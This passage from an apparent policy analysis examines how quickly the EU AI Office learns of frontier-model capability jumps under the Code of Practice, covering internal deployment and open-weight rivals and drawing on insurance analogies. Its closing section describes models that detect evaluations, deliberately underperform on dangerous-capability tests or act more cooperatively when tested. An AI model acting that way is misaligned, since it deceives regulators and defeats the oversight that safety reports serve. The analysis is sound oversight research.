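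pL + (1 − p)T/2.

For example, if the trigger catches 70% of jumps (p = 0.7) and each resulting report arrives after one month (L = 1), the mean delay with yearly reports is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months. It falls to 1.6 months with six-monthly reports and 1.15 months with quarterly reports. These values of p and L are illustrative, since developers have not published the data needed to estimate them.

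The formula assumes that scheduled reports take no time to produce. If they take a month, the mean delay in this example increases by 0.3 months. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a scheduled report arrives before the triggered one, so the quarterly figure is slightly too high. The correct value is 1.03 months.

The next table shows the mean delay when the trigger catches different shares of jumps, again with L = 1.

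| Share of jumps the trigger catches | Yearly reports | Six-monthly reports | Quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 months | 2.4 months | 1.35 months |
| 70% | 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 1.15 months |
| 90% | 1.5 months | 1.2 months | 1.05 months |

If a developer that reports yearly raises the share of capability jumps its trigger catches from 70% to 90%, the mean delay falls to 1.5 months. That is slightly better than keeping the share at 70% and reporting every six months. The two improvements are equal if the trigger catches 88%. But if the trigger catches only 30% of jumps, the developer would have to raise that share to 72% to match the benefit of reporting every six months. Reporting more often is then probably easier, because the developer can change its schedule more reliably than it can more than double the share of jumps it catches.

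Better detection adds little if reports are already frequent. With quarterly reports, raising the share of jumps the trigger catches from 70% to 90% shortens the mean delay by only 0.1 months, or three days. Faster triggered reports help more. When the trigger catches 70% of jumps, reducing L by one month shortens the mean delay by 0.7 months, whereas reducing the interval between scheduled reports by one month shortens it by only 0.15. The two reductions have the same effect when the trigger catches a third of jumps.

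One month may be too low for L. Australian officials learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach after 83 days, and the Philadelphia police learned of Anthropic's false tip after 81. These delays suggest that L could be closer to 2.7 months, although both cases were incidents rather than capability jumps and the reports did not go to the AI Office. At 70% detection, the mean delay would then be 3.7 months with yearly reports and 2.8 months with six-monthly ones. With quarterly reports, the trigger would hardly help, since the next scheduled report would usually arrive before the triggered one.

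Some delays would also be much longer than the average. With yearly reports and 70% detection, 15% of jumps would go unreported for more than six months, and a jump that happened just after a report could go unreported for almost a year. Six-monthly reports would limit the delay to six months, provided the scheduled report catches everything the trigger missed.

That is a strong assumption when the best models already score near the maximum on many tests. Suppose each scheduled report catches only half of the jumps still undetected, leaving the rest for later reports. With 70% detection and L = 1 again, the mean delay rises from 2.5 to 6.1 months for yearly reports, from 1.6 to 3.4 months for six-monthly ones, and from 1.15 to about two months for quarterly ones. Harder tests would shorten these delays without a change in schedule. A developer that still tested its models on FrontierMath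 Tier 4 could report every month and see almost no change in their scores.

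## How five kinds of capability change reach the regulator

How soon the AI Office learns that a model has become more capable depends mainly on where the change happens. A developer that releases a model that is much better at hacking must have a report ready that day, but if it keeps an equally strong model for its own staff, a report may not be due for months.

The table shows how five capability changes reach the regulator under the Code in 2027, using the developer that released its March model on March 1. "Exposure" is when the change could first harm people outside the team that built the model. The last column gives the closest event in insurance.

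| Change | First to notice | Duty | Report and exposure | Latest date for the AI Office | Insurance event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship, released March 1 | The developer | Model Report | Finished before exposure | March 1; March 22 if the developer may delay the full report | New line of business |
| Upgrade of that model, launched June 1 | The developer | Model Report update | Finished before exposure, but may arrive after it | June 8; June 29 with the delay | Changed reinsurance contract |
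| New method for the unchanged model, shown to the developer on April 12 | Outsiders | Model Report update, if the finding is material | After exposure | No fixed date; June 4 in the earlier example | Court ruling that widens old policies |
| Rival's downloadable model, out on July 1 | Everyone | Model Report from the rival, if it has signed; updates from others, if material | Rival's: before exposure. Others': after | July 1 from the rival; no fixed date for others | Market shock |
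| Stronger internal model, in use from May 3 and released November 1 | The company's staff | Continuous assessment; Model Report only for release | After internal exposure | November 1; November 22 with the delay; possibly never without a release | Change in the insurer's own investments |

### A new flagship model

The Code works best for a new flagship model. The developer knows about the model before anyone else and cannot release it before assessing the risks and writing the report.

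The AI Office may also have had some warning. Under Measure 7.3, each Model Report must outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, how its more advanced models may differ from current ones, and which new safeguards it plans for them. The developer could therefore have disclosed in a September 2026 report that its next model would work unattended for days. But this would be a forecast, and Samwald and colleagues specify that the AI Office will treat such plans as subject to change. The developer does not breach the Code if the new model turns out much stronger than it expected.

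Releasing a model most resembles starting a new line of insurance business, because the company chooses the date and can study the risk in advance. The two differ in how far the damage can spread. If the home insurer sells 1,000 cyber policies that each pay at most €1 million, it cannot lose more than €1 billion on them. If it stops selling them, the last one expires within a year. A model may have millions of users within days, no contract limits the harm they can do with it, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

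### An upgrade with more tools or computing power

Suppose that on June 1 the developer gives the March model a web browser and twice the computing power for each answer. If this undermines the case for acceptable risk, the developer must finish a new assessment and an updated report before the launch.

The AI Office may nevertheless receive the report later than it would for a new model. A first Model Report is due by release, whereas an update is due within five business days of the company's approval. If management approves the update on June 1 and engineers switch on the browser later that day, the Office may not receive the report until June 8. With the 15-day extension, the full report could arrive on June 29, four weeks after customers began using the upgrade.

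Products that share a pre-training run legally count as one model, so a product with a new name and much greater abilities may count only as an upgrade, and its developer could then claim the later deadline. The Code gives no reason for the different deadlines. A company that wants to avoid an argument can send the updated report by the day of launch.

An insurer can also take on more risk without selling anything new by changing its reinsurance. Suppose the home insurer's reinsurers used to pay for flood losses above €20 million and now pay only above €40 million. One large flood could then cost the insurer up to €20 million more, a figure it can work out from the contract before signing. A developer that doubles its computing power can't calculate how many more cyberattacks its model will complete. It has to test the model, and the result may be unexpected.

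### A method that outsiders discover

In the next case, the developer changes nothing. Suppose a security company discovers that 100 copies of the March model, working on the same task while another program selects the best attempt, can carry out attacks that the model failed at in every test before release. Anyone with enough money could have done this since March 1, so any report will come after the exposure began.

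Before the regulator hears of the method, the security company must publish it or tell the developer, and the developer must accept that it is material. The developer then has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. In the earlier example, a researcher's warning on April 12 led to a report on June 4. A criminal who found the same method would not warn anyone, so the developer might learn of it only from its own monitoring or from a victim. The six-month update is not a reliable backup, because the developer may argue that the model's capabilities have not changed.

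Someone who discovers a capability change but does not trust the developer can go directly to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues require developers identifying a model's risks to take account of relevant information from the Office, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and networks of safety institutes that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The developer could therefore learn of the change from the regulator.

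The closest insurance equivalent may be a court ruling that an existing policy covers more than the insurer thought, as some restaurants hoped for during the pandemic. Such a ruling increases the insurer's risk without changing the policy's wording. The insurer knows the date of the ruling and how many such policies it has sold, and customers must file a claim to be paid. People who misuse a model, by contrast, have good reason to hide it from the developer.

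### A rival's downloadable model

Another company's release can change the risks a developer has described, even if the developer followed every rule. The clearest cases involve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points means little.

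The estimated lag also depends on the field and on when it is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives earlier figures. AISI made its own estimate for hacking in the summer of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag in general ability on December 3.

| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
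|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months, on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, the gap to the closed models of March and April was only four or five months. The rise from AISI's figure to Epoch AI's therefore does not prove that open models are falling behind. AISI had also found a gap of six to ten months for older open models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, was more cautious about GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than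 the strongest closed American models.

With a lag of six or seven months, anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as the March model did at release by September or October 2027. The developer's first six-month update on the March model is due on September 1. If the developer accepted the risk of hacking because a filter blocks dangerous requests, that reasoning in its Model Report may still be right about the March model by then. But once a comparable model can be downloaded, the filter no longer keeps attackers from getting the ability.

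In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users.

A rival's model is easy to notice, and there may even be advance warning. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights at first to finish its safety work. Determining who must report is much harder. A rival that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by release. Several large Chinese developers have not signed. The AI Act still binds them if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but the Code's deadlines do not.

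Other developers must update their own reports only if the rival's model materially undermines their reasoning. The Code mentions studying competitors' capabilities as a way to gather information about risks, and it lists the balance between attack and defence as a source of risk. A developer that relied on attackers lacking good hacking tools of their own should therefore reconsider. But it could also argue that its model now adds less danger, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for a single model, but it is worrying if every company makes it, because no report would then describe the increase in total risk.

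A rival's release may reduce a developer's duties. Under Commitment 6, a company need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little. GLM-5.3's small lead over GPT-5.4 on one hacking index would probably not be enough to exempt GPT-5.4, because the Code does not limit the comparison of capabilities to one field.

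The six-month update may not help either, because a developer can skip it if its own model has not changed. The AI Office would read about the rival in the news, but without new reports it would not know which developers' safety arguments still hold.

Like a rival's release of an open model, a market shock comes from outside and affects the whole industry on the same day. But when share prices fall, the loss appears in every insurer's next quarterly figures, whether or not the board considers it significant. A rival's model doesn't appear in a developer's records in this way. The model also remains available, while share prices may recover. Supervisors could still respond to both in the same way. Belgium's supervisor asked every insurer for an assessment during the pandemic, and the AI Office could ask every developer what a particular open model changes.

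### A stronger model used only inside the company

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and that Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release. These models can write the company's code or help train their successors. They can also harm outsiders, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed mainly to a model it had never released.

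Only the company's staff can notice such a model at first, and Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, sets out the main argument against coverage. For general-purpose models, the Act's article on scope refers to placing them on the market, not to "putting into service", so internal use may not count. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises a related exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

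A developer whose internal model writes most of the code for its chatbot would struggle to call that work inessential to the product. The Act also excludes research and development before release, but Apollo Research reads this exclusion as ending once anyone uses the model, including the company's own staff. Until the Commission or a court decides how to read the Act, a company can choose the interpretation that suits it.

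Signatories to the Code must do more. They must account in the Framework for the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", assess risks continuously, and stop using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But the deadline for the Model Report depends on when the model is released. In the example, the company's staff begin to use the model on May 3, and the AI Office must have the report by November 1, six months later. If the company never releases the model, the Code sets no deadline for the report.

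Some information may arrive sooner. The company may have to notify the Commission that the model exists, and it would have to report a serious incident within days. A Model Report on a released model must also describe how the company uses that model to develop, oversee or test others. None of this gives the AI Office the internal model's test results. California's summaries of internal risk, due every three months by default, come closer to doing so.

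An insurer has no comparable way to keep a risk out of its regulator's sight. If the home insurer sells government bonds and buys shares, customers won't notice, but the change will appear in its quarterly figures and its next ORSA, or in an early ORSA if the change is significant. Solvency II requires the report to cover the whole company. Under the Code, the company-wide document is the Framework, which describes methods, while the results appear in reports on released models.

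### Proposals for reports that do not depend on a release

Proposals in two publications from April 2026 would close much of this gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is the more precise about timing. It proposes a report whenever a developer significantly changes how it uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Each report would cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. New uses on "privileged" tasks would require a report even if the developer thinks its earlier safety argument covers them. For example, a company that let a model review the security of the company's own computers would have to report this even if it said the overall risk was the same.

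Under this rule, the AI Office would hear about the May 3 model by August 1, three months earlier than the Code requires.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers a common standard for reports under the Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under this standard, a company would report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would include an argument for why this is safe. The company would then have to write the report by May 3. According to the guide, all three sets of rules already require reports on internal use. For the Code, this interpretation is convincing about what a Model Report must contain but less convincing about when it is due, because nothing in Commitment 7 requires a first report before release.

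The two proposals would fail in different circumstances. If developers report only when they have a stronger model, the regulator won't learn that a company has given the same model more and more authority. A 90-day limit between reports would cover that case, but a developer could run a new model for almost three months before reporting it if the model arrived the day after a report and the developer didn't consider it a significant change.

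### Stale information or too much paperwork

The case for frequent reports is strongest where a trigger may fail, as with outsiders' discoveries, rivals' models and internal use. A report due on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone deciding that something important has happened. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* accepts that reports on significant changes could be more informative than scheduled ones, but notes that they rely on developers to monitor themselves and could strain developers' staff.

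Self-monitoring is a weakness because the company that decides whether a change is material also pays for the report and may have to delay a product. CSET similarly worries that commercial interests can make developers less cautious when they have not set a threshold for acceptable risk in advance. Insurers' boards have the same conflict of interest, but their supervisors see new figures every quarter and can question a board that does nothing.

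The burden of more reports depends on what each must contain. If a developer had to repeat a full assessment of one model every three months, with 20 business days of testing each time, its testers would spend 80 business days a year on these reports, about a third of the working year. The testers also look for new dangers and repair safeguards, and would have less time for both. A developer with a strong general model and a separate strong programming model might need two teams.

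Most quarterly reports would not need so much work. The Code already lets a developer reuse any parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. Repeating an automated hacking test takes much less work than repeating a laboratory study with volunteers. Short quarterly reports with new test scores, uses and incidents would take far less work than four Model Reports, but would give the AI Office less evidence to check.

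Developers have shown some willingness to report on a schedule. Anthropic has promised public Risk Reports every three to six months, although no law requires that interval. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had also voiced support for the Code, which included a six-month update, by July 2025, according to CSET. This is weaker evidence, because a developer can support the Code as a whole without favoring that deadline.

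### Small changes that add up

Triggers work especially poorly for changes that are harmless individually. Suppose the March model attempts the ten-step cyberattack from the previous section and succeeds at each step 80% of the time. In April the developer gives the model more computing power, in May an outsider publishes better instructions for it, and in June someone releases a free tool that corrects some of its errors. Each change raises the success rate per step by three percentage points.

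| Month | Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 11% |
| April | 83% | 16% |
| May | 86% | 22% |
| June | 89% | 31% |

The model now completes the attack almost three times as often. A developer that compares each month with the previous one might never see a material change, especially since it made only one of the three changes itself. Under the Code, it should compare the June figure with the case it made in March. It can do that only if someone repeats the test in June with the new instructions and the free tool.

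A scheduled report requires the developer to make that comparison. The Code's lighter tests could do the same with less work if the developer fixed their dates in advance and always measured against the last Model Report. However, the AI Office would not learn the results, because the developer does not have to send them.

### Hurried assessments

Frequent deadlines can also make each report worse, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. If a thorough report takes two months to prepare and the next is due a month later, staff have only that month to fix what they found.

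But a report may be less rushed when no release depends on it. In the last week before a launch, every extra day of testing delays sales, which gives the company a reason to cut the tests short. It has less reason to do so when the model is already on the market or only staff use it. It also has less reason to finish the tests, so such a report needs a firm date more than a pre-release report does.

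### When a model suspects a test

Even a monthly report would be of little use if models behaved differently in tests than elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that help people supervise AI systems are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

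A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still behave normally. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

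O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and others that act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. Either behavior would make a Model Report too reassuring to a regulator. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should also be better at concealing what they can do.

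Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of cyberattacks when it believes they are real and 40% when it suspects a test, and the developer's Framework requires stronger safeguards at 50% or above. Four quarterly reports based on tests the model suspected would each give 40%, and the model would appear to the AI Office to be stable and below the threshold. A single yearly report based on a test the model could not recognise would give 60%, which is above the threshold.

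The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques against this kind of deception but cannot guarantee that those techniques work. Records of real use are a useful check, since the model is less likely to treat a real customer's request as a test. But these records show only what people have asked for so far, so an ability that nobody has tried to use would still be missing from the report.
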